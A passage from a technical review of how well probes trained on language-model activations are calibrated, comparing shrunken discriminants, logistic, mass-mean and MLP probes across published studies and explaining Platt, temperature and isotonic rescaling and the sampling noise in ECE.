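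Weak shrinkage inflates the logits, as a weak penalty does in logistic regression, but they grow faster as the shrinkage weakens. In the zero-variance directions, all training items of a class coincide, so those directions separate the training data perfectly, and the probe's weights along them are proportional to 1/λ. Cutting λ tenfold can multiply the logits by nearly ten, whereas cutting a weak L2 penalty tenfold in the earlier two-point example added only about 2.

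Elkhalil and colleagues derive the mean and variance of the shrunken discriminant's logit for large n and d. These determine its slope. The next table gives the slope when D² = 4, variance is equal in all directions and there are twice as many dimensions as training items, with shrinkage of the form (S + λI)⁻¹.

| λ | Logit of the average true item | Calibration slope | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
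| 0.01 | 101 | 0.003 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 10.8 | 0.04 | 67% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.39 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 3.6 | 72% |

The slope changes by a factor of about 1,000 while accuracy changes by six percentage points. The probe is calibrated at λ ≈ 2.6. Accuracy keeps rising with λ in this example because all directions have equal variance, so modeling the covariance has no benefit. With strongly correlated activations, an intermediate λ would generally give the best accuracy.

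Elkhalil and colleagues choose the amount of shrinkage that minimizes the estimated error rate, but this choice does not control the scale. *Regularization in High-Dimensional Regression and Classification via Random Matrix Theory* (2020) also selects shrinkage for classification accuracy. It reports that nonlinear shrinkage, which can adjust each estimated variance by a different amount, can be much more accurate than adding the same constant to all of them.

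In the Gaussian model with balanced classes and unlimited data, a logistic probe with an L2 penalty has the same direction as a shrunken discriminant. Setting the gradient of the penalized logistic loss to zero gives a weight vector proportional to (Σ + κI)⁻¹θ for some positive κ.

### Discriminant analysis compared with logistic regression

Efron compared linear discriminant analysis with logistic regression in 1975 for Gaussian classes with equal covariance, holding d fixed while n grows. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, restate the result and extend it to other classifiers. Relative efficiency is the discriminant's excess error divided by that of logistic regression. For balanced classes it is 0.995 at D = 1, 0.90 at D = 2, 0.64 at D = 3 and 0.34 at D = 4. At D = 4, logistic regression needs about three times as many training items to match the discriminant.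 An item far from the boundary still helps the discriminant estimate the means and covariance, but it hardly changes the weights of a logistic probe.

Lee and Wang confirmed the ranking in simulations with five dimensions and 50 to 1,000 training items. With so few dimensions, the discriminant's scale is also reliable. Their formula for the variance of its weights implies a standard error of about 6% for the weight along the true direction, at D = 2 and with 800 items.

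The choice of loss function also affects scale. Under the Gaussian model with balanced classes and unlimited data, a support vector machine finds the correct direction, but its weight vector is 0.72 times the correct length at D = 2 and 0.58 times at D = 4. Boosting, in a simple linear form, gives exactly half the correct length. Passing either output through a sigmoid would produce underconfident scores, but the error would not depend on the units of the activations, unlike the error from a raw mass-mean probe.

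The discriminant's advantage depends on the Gaussian model. Logistic regression makes a weaker assumption, and one part of its calibration, unlike the discriminant's, is guaranteed for any distribution. At the minimum of the unpenalized loss, the calibration slope on the training items is always 1. Given enough data, refitting the slope and offset on new items therefore gives 1 and 0, even if the true log-odds are not linear.

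Suppose a one-dimensional activation is always +1 or −1, and there are equally many true and false items. The activation is +1 for 90% of true items and −1 for 90% of false items. The class means are then 0.8 and −0.8, and the within-class variance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The linear discriminant gives an activation of +1 a logit of 1.6/0.36 = 4.4, or a score of 0.988, however large the training set. The correct score is 0.9, which logistic regression finds. The discriminant's calibration slope, the correct logit divided by the discriminant's logit, is 0.49.

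When true and false items have different variances, no single slope gives correct scores at every activation. Suppose true items follow N(1.5, 1) and false items follow N(−1.5, 4), so the pooled variance is 2.5. The discriminant is overconfident at an activation of 4, where it gives a score of 0.99 but only 79% of items are true, because the false items are more spread out. It is underconfident at −1.5, where it gives a score of 0.14 but only 2% of items are true.

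### Evidence on whether truth is a mean shift

The Gaussian formulas apply best if true and false activations form two clouds with the same shape but different centers. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Confidence Manifold* that they do. They used 11 language models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions with correct and incorrect answers. They projected the activations onto a few directions chosen by partial least squares, which looks for directions that covary strongly with the labels. With eight directions, a logistic probe, the distance to the two class means, and the Mahalanobis distance reached AUROCs within 0.02 of one another on each of nine models.

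The comparison for Qwen2-7B includes classifiers that allow for departures from a mean shift:

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.910 |
| Distance to the two class means | 0.913 |
| Linear discriminant (shared covariance) | 0.913 |
| Quadratic discriminant (one covariance per class) | 0.921 |
| Two prototypes per class | 0.886 |
| Three prototypes per class | 0.897 |

Modeling a separate covariance for each class raises AUROC by about 0.01, and splitting each class into clusters lowers it. Cho and colleagues conclude that each class forms a single cluster and that the classes differ mainly in their means. These changes in AUROC call for some caution, because it varied by about 0.04 between test folds, and splitting a class can lower it simply because each cluster's mean is computed from fewer items.

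Their results also suggest that covariance matters in the full activation space. With two classes, the first partial-least-squares direction is the difference of means. Adding the next few directions raised the AUROC on all 11 models, by 0.02 to 0.07. If activations varied equally in all directions, the difference of means would be the best direction, and further directions would add only noise. The gain is consistent with other features overlapping with truth, which would make a plain mass-mean probe less sharp than it could be.

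As the number of labels grew, distance to the class means began to slightly outperform logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.894 at 400 labels. This fits Efron's ranking of the methods. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so none of these comparisons tests whether Σ⁻¹θ has the right length. If the Gaussian model holds, an AUROC of 0.91 corresponds to D ≈ 1.9, and a calibrated probe would score the average correct answer at about 0.86.

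The confidence formula that Cho and colleagues give for their centroid method would not generally produce this score. Its logit is the distance to the incorrect-class mean minus the distance to the correct-class mean. This difference cannot exceed the distance between the two means. If the means are 2 units apart, no answer can score above 0.88, however strong the evidence, and changing the units changes this maximum.

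Other datasets depart more clearly from two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. In Marks and Tegmark's visualizations, statements about companies form three clusters, one for each sentence template. Their affirmative and negated statements about cities have truth directions roughly at right angles, so the pooled data have at least two different shifts between the false and true means. Fitting a single covariance matrix then counts the differences between clusters as Gaussian spread, and the discriminant's log-odds are no longer exact.

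Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad question whether a single axis is enough. They tested 16 language models on true statements, false statements, and statements that are neither, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which uses invented names. They conclude that the models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically, and that the "neither" statements have a separate signal. Mean-difference probes confidently classified such statements as true or false. The probes may still be well calibrated on ordinary true and false statements, but a slope fitted to those statements can't make the scores meaningful for a third group that the Gaussian model leaves out.

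## Experiments comparing linear and neural-network probes on the same activations

The hidden layers of an MLP probe let its decision boundary curve and change how its logits respond to training and to a regularization penalty. There are good theoretical reasons to expect an MLP to give scores closer to 0 or 1 than a linear probe does. But published comparisons have produced conflicting results, and none varies both the kind of probe and the strength of regularization.

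### Why hidden layers can make a probe sharper

In an MLP with one hidden layer, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus an offset. If the unit uses the common ReLU function, it then replaces a negative result with zero. The logit is a weighted sum of the units' outputs plus another offset.

Hidden units let a probe separate training sets that a linear probe cannot. Suppose each activation is a single number h, with true items at −1 and +1 and a false item at 0. No threshold on h separates the true items from the false one. But the outputs of two hidden units, max(0, h) and max(0, −h), sum to |h|, and the logit |h| − 0.5 classifies all three items correctly. An MLP with one hidden unit per training item can fit any labels, as long as no two items share an activation.

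Once the MLP has separated the data, increasing the weights keeps lowering the loss, as it does for a logistic probe, but the MLP's logits grow faster than its weights. Doubling the input of a ReLU unit doubles its output, so doubling every weight, with the offsets adjusted to match, multiplies the logit by four with one hidden layer and by eight with two.

An L2 penalty also affects an MLP differently from a linear probe. In the earlier example, with a true item at +1 and a false one at −1, a linear probe needs weight m to give both items a margin of m, so its penalty is (λ/2)m². An MLP can reach the same margin with one hidden unit that stays active on both items, with incoming weight u, outgoing weight v and uv = m. Its penalty is smallest when u = v = √m, where it equals λm if the offsets are unpenalized. Minimizing the loss plus this penalty, ln(1 + e^(−m)) + λm, gives 1/(1 + e^m) =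 λ, so the true item's score is 1 − λ for any λ up to 0.5. For larger λ, the best weights are zero.

| λ | Score of the true item, linear probe | Score of the true item, MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9993 | 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The MLP computes a linear function here, so its hidden unit adds nothing. Yet its scores are more confident than the linear probe's under a weak penalty and less confident under a strong one, so the same λ doesn't regularize the two probes equally.

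The concern that neural networks are overconfident comes from image classification. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the deep networks of the time were much more overconfident than a small network from the 1990s. Calibration worsened as they made networks deeper or wider, and improved with more weight decay, even past the point where accuracy was best. This is a reason to test MLP probes, but it isn't evidence about them, because those networks had far more weights than a typical probe and learned their own features.

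### Kale's comparison of four probes

The most detailed comparison on language-model activations is in an appendix by Kale. Five open models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters answered questions on factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics. Each model was then prompted for the probability that its answer was correct. The probe's input was the activation at the last token of that prompt, and its label was whether the answer was correct.

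Kale standardized the activations, reduced them to 128 principal components, and used 600 training and 400 test items per domain. The table gives the ECE, computed with ten equal-width bins and averaged over the five models.

| Probe | Factual | Logic | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| Ridge regression | 0.222 | 0.263 | 0.332 |
| One-layer MLP | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
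| Two-layer MLP | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.478 |

Linear probes also had a lower ECE than nonlinear ones when they read activations from before the model answered: 0.156 to 0.275 for logistic regression, compared with 0.354 to 0.461 for the MLPs. Kale concludes that information about confidence is "already largely linearly separable within hidden states" and that extra capacity mainly causes overfitting.

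The results do not show that correct and incorrect answers are linearly separable in general. If they were, a good linear probe would have an AUROC near 1, but in the main experiments the logistic probes reached 0.756 on factual questions, 0.722 on logic and 0.668 on math. Testing the weaker claim that a linear probe extracts most of the available information would require comparing the AUROC of the linear probes with that of the MLPs, but the appendix gives only the ECE.

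The ridge results show that a probe's ECE indicates little about the shape of its decision boundary. On factual questions, the ECE of ridge regression differs by 0.118 from that of logistic regression, which is also linear, and by 0.109 from that of the one-layer MLP. Switching the loss function within the linear family thus changed the ECE about as much as adding a hidden layer did.

### How overconfident the MLPs must have been

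ECE values as high as 0.48 leave little doubt that the probe is overconfident, even though ECE discards the sign of the error. If a probe is underconfident at every score, its ECE equals its accuracy minus its average confidence. Average confidence is at least 0.5, so an ECE of 0.481 would require an accuracy of at least 98%. If the probe is overconfident at every score, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, and the same ECE would require an accuracy of at most 52%. Overconfidence is far more plausible for math questions, where the logistic probe's AUROC was only 0.668.

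A rough calculation separates the effect of sharpness on ECE from the effect of lost accuracy. Under the Gaussian model with balanced classes, the logistic probes' AUROCs correspond to the accuracies below. If a probe with one of these accuracies gave only scores of 0 or 1, its ECE would equal its error rate.

| Domain | Accuracy implied by the logistic AUROC | ECE if every score were 0 or 1 | ECE of the two MLPs |
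|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69% | 0.31 | 0.33 and 0.39 |
| Logic | 66% | 0.34 | 0.45 and 0.40 |
| Math | 62% | 0.38 | 0.48 and 0.48 |

Extreme scores alone could explain nearly all of the one-layer MLP's ECE on factual questions, but not on logic and math. The MLPs were therefore probably also less accurate than the logistic probe on logic and math, which supports the second half of Kale's conclusion, that the MLPs overfitted.

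Overfitting is easy with so few items. A logistic probe on 128 components has 129 parameters, and by Cover's result it almost certainly could not separate 600 items with coin-flip labels. An MLP with 100 hidden units would have 13,001 parameters, more than enough to memorize such labels. Even the logistic probes improved with more data. Their average ECE was 0.21 to 0.29 with 25 training items, depending on the language model, and 0.14 to 0.20 with 500.

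It is less clear that the hidden layers themselves caused the overconfidence. Kale's logistic probe used scikit-learn's default penalty, C = 1, which is λ ≈ 0.0017 for 600 items. The paper does not report the MLPs' size, penalty or stopping rule. If they also used scikit-learn's defaults, the penalty on their weights was 10,000 times weaker, because the default is 0.0001/n for the library's MLP classifier and 1/n for its logistic regression. The comparison would then be between a lightly penalized linear probe and an almost unpenalized nonlinear one. A small MLP with a tuned penalty or early stopping might have given much more moderate scores on the same activations.

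### Studies in which MLP probes did no worse

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that two-layer MLP probes performed no differently from linear probes, but it reports this in one sentence, without numbers. Its main measure is the Brier score, which depends on discrimination as well as calibration, so probes with equal Brier scores could still have somewhat different ECEs.

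Their setup avoids several conditions that favor overconfidence. They had between 348 and 12,000 training questions per dataset, with more than 7,000 for three of the seven. They also tuned the learning rate, weight decay, number of epochs and loss function of their linear probes on validation data. Every final probe used a weight decay of 0.01 and 100 epochs, the shortest training time they tried. They do not state whether they tuned the MLPs in the same way.

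The labels matter too. Yang and colleagues wanted to predict how often a model solves a question, so they sampled 100 answers to each question and used the fraction that was correct as the label. With a label of q, the logistic loss of an item is

−q ln σ(z) − (1 − q) ln(1 − σ(z)),

and its derivative with respect to the logit is σ(z) − q. If a model solves a question in 70 of 100 attempts, the loss is therefore lowest at a score of 0.70, or a logit of 0.85. An MLP that memorized this item would give it a score of 0.70. With a single answer as the label, an MLP that memorized the item would push its score towards 0 or 1.

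Fractional labels encourage overconfidence in MLPs much less than Kale's labels do. They do not prevent it entirely, because the loss on a question that the model always or never solves is still lowest at an infinite logit. Such questions are probably common on GSM8K, a set of school math problems on which the three models averaged 93% to 96% accuracy. The two findings are compatible if hidden layers are harmful mainly when labels are binary, data are scarce and the penalty is weak.

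The linear probes of Yang and colleagues also mostly had lower calibration errors than Kale's. Their ECE was below 0.07 in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, and between 0.109 and 0.146 in the other four. Those four came from AIME (competition math), which had only 918 training questions and 90 test questions, and GPQA (graduate-level science), which had only 348 and 198. A small test set by itself inflates the ECE, because the observed frequency in each bin is noisy.

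In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the MLP probe had the lower ECE, and the linear probe the lower Brier score:

| Measure | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, raw scores | 0.141 | 0.125 |
| ECE after recalibration | 0.072 | 0.039 |
| Brier score, raw scores | 0.198 | 0.202 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.184 | 0.196 |

Recalibration lowered the linear probe's Brier score by 0.014 and the MLP's by only 0.006. This suggests that the MLP's raw scores were better calibrated but distinguished less well between correct and incorrect cases. Kale found the opposite for calibration, so an MLP probe is not always the less calibrated of the two.

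*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) used a grid search to choose the hidden size of its answer-correctness probes, including a size of zero, which makes the probe linear. Many of the selected probes were linear, and all of them had an ECE below 0.1 and an AUROC above 0.7 on data like their training data. This is better evidence than Kale's that a linear readout is often enough, because the search also tried nonlinear probes of several sizes. But it gives little information about how sharp an MLP's scores would have been where the search chose a linear probe.

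*Thought calibration* (2025) compared linear probes, MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 32 to 128 units, and a small transformer. Performance differences were inconsistent and the generalization gap was large, and the paper settled on linear probes for simplicity and to avoid overfitting. The MLPs stopped training when the area under the ROC curve on a held-out tenth of the training data had not improved for ten epochs. They otherwise used scikit-learn's defaults, including the very weak penalty. Because the area under the curve depends on how examples are ranked and not on the scale of the logits, an MLP can keep training, and its logits can keep growing, as long as the ranking still improves slightly.

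### Flexible probes of other kinds

Random forests are a useful nonlinear comparison because they have no weight vector that can grow during training. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained forests of 500 decision trees on activations to predict whether a language model's output was correct. A decision tree sorts items with a series of yes/no questions, and the forest averages the trees' estimates. Adding trees makes that average more stable without pushing it towards 0 or 1. The trees can be overconfident if they split the training data into very small groups. Subramani and colleagues limited this splitting by allowing each tree at most ten questions in a row.

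The study does not compare linear probes with MLPs. In early experiments mentioned in a footnote, forests did slightly better than logistic regression and support vector machines, but no numbers are given. Without recalibration, the forests had a moderate calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of the ECE that needs no bins. On multiple-choice questions, this error averaged about 0.07 across six language models when the forests used activations from late layers. So a probe with a flexible boundary does not necessarily give extreme scores.

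Subramani and colleagues also show why ranking probe families by ECE can mislead. If a language model is right half the time, an estimator that gives every correct answer 0.75 and every wrong one 0.25 separates them perfectly but has an ECE of 0.25, which is worse than the ECE of 0 from giving every answer 0.5. A milder version of this problem appears in their results on tool-calling (choosing a software function and its inputs). A method that only recalibrates the language model's own output probability had a calibration error of 0.02, compared with 0.07 for the late-layer forest, but the forest scored higher on their measure of usefulness for decisions, at 0.87 compared with 0.78.

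*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compares attention probes and covariance probes that predict whether a language model's forecast will turn out correct. Both combine activations from many tokens. Attention probes learn how much weight to give each token, while covariance probes use the way activation entries vary together across tokens. The two kinds were about equally good at separating correct forecasts from incorrect ones, but the attention probes were persistently overconfident and the covariance probes were far better calibrated. The overconfidence may arise because learned token weights give a probe another way to fit its training labels, though the different inputs to the final classifier could also matter.

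### Accuracy comparisons and the effect of the penalty

Most comparisons of probe families report only accuracy. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), for example, logistic regression and linear support vector machines were the most accurate truth probes, MLPs were less accurate, and mass-mean probes did reasonably well. Gao and colleagues' RAPTOR experiments are more informative because they include logistic regression with both a fixed and a tuned penalty. They also include a mean-difference probe, whose boundary is halfway between the class means, and xRFM, a nonlinear method. The table gives held-out accuracy at the layer with the best validation accuracy, averaged over six language models.

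| Dataset | Mean difference | Logistic, C = 1 | Logistic, tuned | xRFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (true and false statements) | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| CounterFact (factual claims) | 79.8% | 80.0% | 84.3% | 82.3% |
| Common (everyday claims) | 69.9% | 67.1% | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| Sarcasm (news headlines) | 86.7% | 91.7% | 92.7% | 92.6% |

On Cities, the four probes are within a percentage point of one another, but only at the best layers. For Qwen2.5-3B, the mean-difference probe reached 99.7%, slightly above the tuned logistic probe's 99.5%. Averaged over all layers, the tuned logistic probe reached 92.3% on Cities and the mean-difference probe 88.3%. Even where the probes agree closely, their scores could differ greatly, because the raw mean-difference logit depends on the units of the activations.

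On harder data, the ranking of the probes depends on the penalty. On Common, logistic regression is 2.8 points less accurate than the mean-difference probe if C is fixed at its default of 1, but 3.5 points more accurate if the penalty is tuned. Mistaking the effect of regularization for a difference between probe families probably distorts comparisons of calibration even more, because the penalty acts directly on the length of the weight vector.

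The gap between two probes can depend on how researchers split the data. On CounterFact, the tuned logistic probe led xRFM by 1.94 points when Gao and colleagues split the statements at random, but by only 0.01 points when they kept all statements about the same subject in the same part of the split.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies fits logistic, mass-mean, discriminant and MLP probes to the same truth activations while varying how strongly each is regularized. Doing so would take little compute. Gao and colleagues already fitted probes with 100 penalties at every layer, so saving the logits for the held-out items would have been enough to measure how a logistic probe's calibration slope changes with λ.

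The dataset should be hard enough that the probes make more than a few errors. At 99% accuracy on 300 test statements, a probe makes only about three errors with which to distinguish a justified score of 0.99 from an unjustified 0.9999. CounterFact would work better because accuracy on it is 80% to 90%. All statements about a given subject should go in either the training set or the test set.

The experimenter would train logistic and MLP probes with a wide range of penalties, saving the logits at a series of stopping times for each penalty. Each MLP setting would need several runs because MLPs start from random weights. For the discriminant, the experimenter would vary the shrinkage strength. A mass-mean probe has neither a penalty nor a stopping time, so the experimenter would compare its raw logits with the same logits divided by the within-class variance along its direction.

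Experiments should report AUROC, calibration slope and Brier score for every fit, as well as ECE, because papers bin ECE differently. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses ten bins with equal numbers of examples, while Kale uses bins of equal width. Experiments should also keep the raw scores, because recalibration removes most of the difference in scale between probes. Dies and colleagues, for example, also used a support vector machine and a mass-mean probe to check that their findings did not depend on the probe, but they recalibrated the outputs of both first.

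The same λ does not regularize different probe families equally, so a fair comparison uses each family's best settings, chosen by held-out logistic loss. If the MLP's slope were then about the same as the logistic probe's, the overconfidence in Kale's table would be mostly due to regularization. If the MLP stayed overconfident at every setting that kept its AUROC competitive, the hidden layers would be the cause. Repeating the runs with labels averaged over many sampled answers would test whether such fractional labels explain why Yang and colleagues saw no difference.

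## Calibration measured on fitted probes, before and after rescaling

Researchers usually correct a miscalibrated probe without retraining it, by passing its outputs through a simple function fitted to labeled items the probe has not seen. The size of the correction shows how far off the probe's confidence was.

### Three ways to rescale a score

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T, so the new score is σ(z/T). A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them away from it. Platt scaling also adds an offset:

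new score = σ(az + c).

Temperature scaling is the special case with c = 0 and a = 1/T, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Applying either method to a linear probe gives another linear probe with the same direction, because az + c equals (aw)·h + (ab + c). Before rescaling, the penalty or the stopping time sets the length of w. Rescaling then resets that length using held-out labels.

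If one fits a and c by maximum likelihood, a is the calibration slope, so a value of 0.2 means the logits are five times too large. A poor probe direction can cause part of that excess.

| Raw logit (score) | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Platt scaling, a = 0.5, c = −0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (0.98) | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 1 (0.73) | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| −2 (0.12) | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The middle row shows that only Platt scaling can change accuracy at the 0.5 threshold, because its offset can move a score across 0.5 and no temperature can. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) relies on this difference. Neither method changes the ranking or the AUROC as long as Platt scaling's slope, a, is positive. In that paper, which rescales confidence that language models state in words, a was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task.

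Platt scaling should take the logit as its input, not the score. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) explains that a = 1 and c = 0 then leave a calibrated score unchanged. If the input is the score itself, no values of a and c leave every score unchanged, and all outputs fall between σ(c) and σ(a + c).

Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never decreases. Suppose six held-out items, sorted by score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The method merges neighbors that are in the wrong order and gives each item in the merged group the fraction of the group that is true. The six items get probabilities of 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1. Such a curve can repair errors that no slope and offset can, for example when a probe is overconfident about true items and underconfident about false ones. But here it assigns a probability of exactly 0 based on one item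 and exactly 1 based on two, and it no longer ranks the three merged items.

### Calibration of the medical probes

Mishra and colleagues measured calibration before and after rescaling. They fitted their logistic probes (C = 1) to 800 activations from 400 medical facts. There were fewer items than dimensions, so the training data were almost certainly separable.

The other 100 facts appeared in four writing styles: the textbook style of the training data, a patient's wording, clinical shorthand and colloquial language. With four language models, this gives 16 conditions. The authors fitted the calibrators on half of the held-out items and computed the ECE on the other half (100 items). The table shows averages over the four models.

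| Style of the test items | Raw ECE | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook (same as training) | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| All 16 conditions | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

The averages in the last row mix the effect of fitting with the effect of a change in style. Only the textbook row isolates the effect of fitting. The raw ECE is 0.231 in that row and averages 0.378 across the other three styles, so the overall average of 0.341 is about 50% too high as an estimate of a freshly fitted probe's miscalibration.

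Accuracy plus ECE gives the average confidence of a consistently overconfident probe, so the textbook results also show roughly how sharp the scores were. The next table applies this calculation to all 200 held-out textbook items.

| Language model | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Implied average confidence | ECE if every score were 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.0% | 0.268 | 91% | 0.360 |
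| Gemma-3-4B | 69.5% | 0.224 | 92% | 0.305 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 0.194 | 93% | 0.265 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0% | 0.199 | 94% | 0.260 |

The four probes were about equally confident, and most of the difference in their ECE comes from differences in accuracy. The Gemma-2-2B probe had the worst ECE even though its scores were probably the least sharp. For all four probes, the ECE was about three quarters of what it would have been if every score had been saturated at 0 or 1.

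The paper reports no fitted slopes, but the p-value question described earlier allows a rough estimate for Llama-3-8B. Platt scaling moved its two scores from 1.000 and 0.003 to 0.795 and 0.249. If the scaling was fitted on logits, the slope was at most about 0.19, so the raw logits were at least five times too large. However, the paper describes the input as the raw scores. If that description is literal, the fit would have squeezed every score into the range from 0.25 to 0.80, and it would not give a slope in the usual sense.

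They attribute the smaller gains from isotonic regression to overfitting on a small sample. That can't be the whole explanation, because isotonic regression did almost as well as Platt scaling in the textbook style, where the sample was just as small. They don't make clear whether they refitted the calibrators for each style. If they fitted them once, on textbook items, isotonic regression's flexible curve would probably transfer worse to the other styles than Platt scaling's slope and offset.

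Other studies suggest that fewer dimensions or a stronger penalty would have reduced the calibration error. Kale's logistic probes, which used the same C on activations reduced to 128 components, had an ECE of 0.104 and almost the same AUROC on factual questions. A probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) with C = 0.005, a penalty 200 times stronger at equal sample size, had an average ECE of about 0.05 over four question-answering datasets. Neither comparison is controlled, because the questions and the language models differ.

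Mishra and colleagues also tried a difference-of-means probe and an MLP probe. In the textbook style, the difference-of-means probe had an average AUROC of 0.754, against 0.776 for the logistic probe. In a separate comparison, the MLP reached 0.807 against 0.780 for the logistic probe, and their confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 conditions. However, they measured calibration only for the logistic probe. The difference-of-means probe outputs a plain projection onto a direction of length 1, so its ECE can't be computed without first choosing a scale. The study therefore shows that the three kinds of probe rank medical answers about equally well, but not which of them is overconfident.

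### Why probes on GPT-J looked well calibrated

An older study, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), found much better calibration in linear probes trained on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The probes were well calibrated on three question-answering datasets, judging by a plot of confidence against accuracy, but the paper gives no ECE. Their accuracies were 62.5%, 71.0% and 88.6%, so uniformly extreme scores would have shown up in the plot as overconfidence.

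Sample size is the most obvious difference. Liu and colleagues trained on the full training split of each dataset, and the published splits contain roughly 9,000 to 12,000 questions. GPT-J and Llama-3-8B both have 4,096-dimensional activations, so these probes had more than ten times as many training items per dimension as the medical probe on Llama.

Having two or three items per dimension may prevent separation when the labels are hard to predict, but this is probably not a full explanation. Under the Gaussian theory, an unpenalized probe trained to convergence should still be considerably overconfident. A penalty, early stopping or activations that vary in relatively few directions could account for the rest. The paper's main text mentions a logistic objective but no penalty or stopping rule, so it is unclear which of these mattered.

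The scores also differ in kind, because Liu and colleagues divided each answer's score by the sum of the scores for all answers to the same question. If a probe gives two rival answers 0.99 and 0.98, both become about 0.50, which removes much of the false confidence. The division can also raise confidence, turning 0.01 and 0.0001 into about 0.99 and 0.01. It would not help with the p-value question, where the medical probe confidently scored one answer high and the other low and was wrong about both.

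### Training with squared error

A probe's confidence can also be limited during training. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a language model had correctly judged which of two responses was better. They used the Brier score as the loss and no sigmoid, so the probe's output is w·h + b, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

With y coded as 1 or 0, the squared loss (w·h + b − y)² has a derivative of 2(w·h + b − y) with respect to the output, which is zero when the output equals the label. For a true item, outputs of 1.2 and 0.8 give the same loss. In the earlier example, with a true item at +1 and a false one at −1, training converges to w = 0.5 and b = 0.5, where both outputs equal their labels, and longer training does not change them. Logistic loss on the same two items keeps falling as w grows.

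The missing sigmoid matters because squared error applied to σ(z) keeps decreasing as the logit goes to infinity. In the two-point example, w then grows without limit as ½ ln(4t), more slowly than the ln t growth under logistic loss. After a training time of 10,000, it has reached 5.3, compared with 9.2 under logistic loss.

A probe trained with squared error can also memorize arbitrary labels when dimensions outnumber items, but it can be less overconfident than a logistic probe on new items. For example, with 800 coin-flip labels and Gaussian activations with 4,096 entries of equal variance, the shortest weight vector that fits the labels gives new items outputs with a standard deviation of about 0.25 around 0.5. The average confidence is then 0.69 at an accuracy of 0.5, for an ECE of about 0.19. The ECE of an unpenalized logistic probe trained indefinitely would approach 0.5.

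Radharapu and colleagues trained probes on 4,000 examples for ten epochs with a weight decay of 0.01. On held-out examples from the same sources, the ECE for six judges ranged from 0.018 to 0.075 on questions with objectively correct answers, and from 0.039 to 0.093 on human preferences. They also compared cross-entropy (logistic loss) with squared error on three judges. Each cell lists the ECE for the two losses in that order.

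| Test data | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, same sources as training | 0.150 → 0.037 | 0.128 → 0.081 | 0.129 → 0.133 |
| Preference, same sources as training | 0.164 → 0.037 | 0.211 → 0.103 | 0.187 → 0.157 |
| RewardBench, not used in training | 0.065 → 0.120 | 0.080 → 0.148 | 0.096 → 0.191 |

Squared error lowered the ECE in five of six cases on familiar data but raised it in every case on RewardBench. The judges are right more often on RewardBench, and the paper describes the squared-error probes as conservative, so confidence that suited the harder, familiar data was too low there.

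The comparison leaves some doubt about the cause of the gap. The paper takes the clipped linear output as the confidence, without saying whether it applied a sigmoid to the cross-entropy probes' output. It also doesn't include a cross-entropy probe after Platt scaling, which might have closed the gap. Cross-entropy probes do not always need rescaling. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* skips temperature scaling on the grounds that keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss already gives calibrated probes, although its attention probes remained overconfident. For linear probes on image models, *Choosing Training-Time Calibration Objectives for Frozen Foundation-Model Features* compared losses in 15 settings and found that none was best in all of them.

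### How much a measured ECE can show

Even a perfectly calibrated probe has a positive ECE on a finite test set, because the share of true items in each bin varies by chance. For a bin of k items with a true share of p, the expected gap is about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/k). Suppose the scores are calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the probe 75% accurate, about as good as the best medical probes. With n test items in ten equal-width bins, the gaps add up to

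expected ECE ≈ 1/√n.

Sampling noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated probe an ECE of 0.10 on 100 items, 0.05 on 400 and 0.01 on 10,000, or somewhat less if the scores occupy fewer bins. The ECE of 0.086 that Mishra and colleagues measured in the textbook style after Platt scaling is therefore about what perfect calibration would give. They note that 15 of their 16 conditions stayed above 0.05, a common threshold for good calibration, but on 100 items a perfectly calibrated probe would often exceed it too. The ECE before scaling, 0.231, is far too large to be noise.

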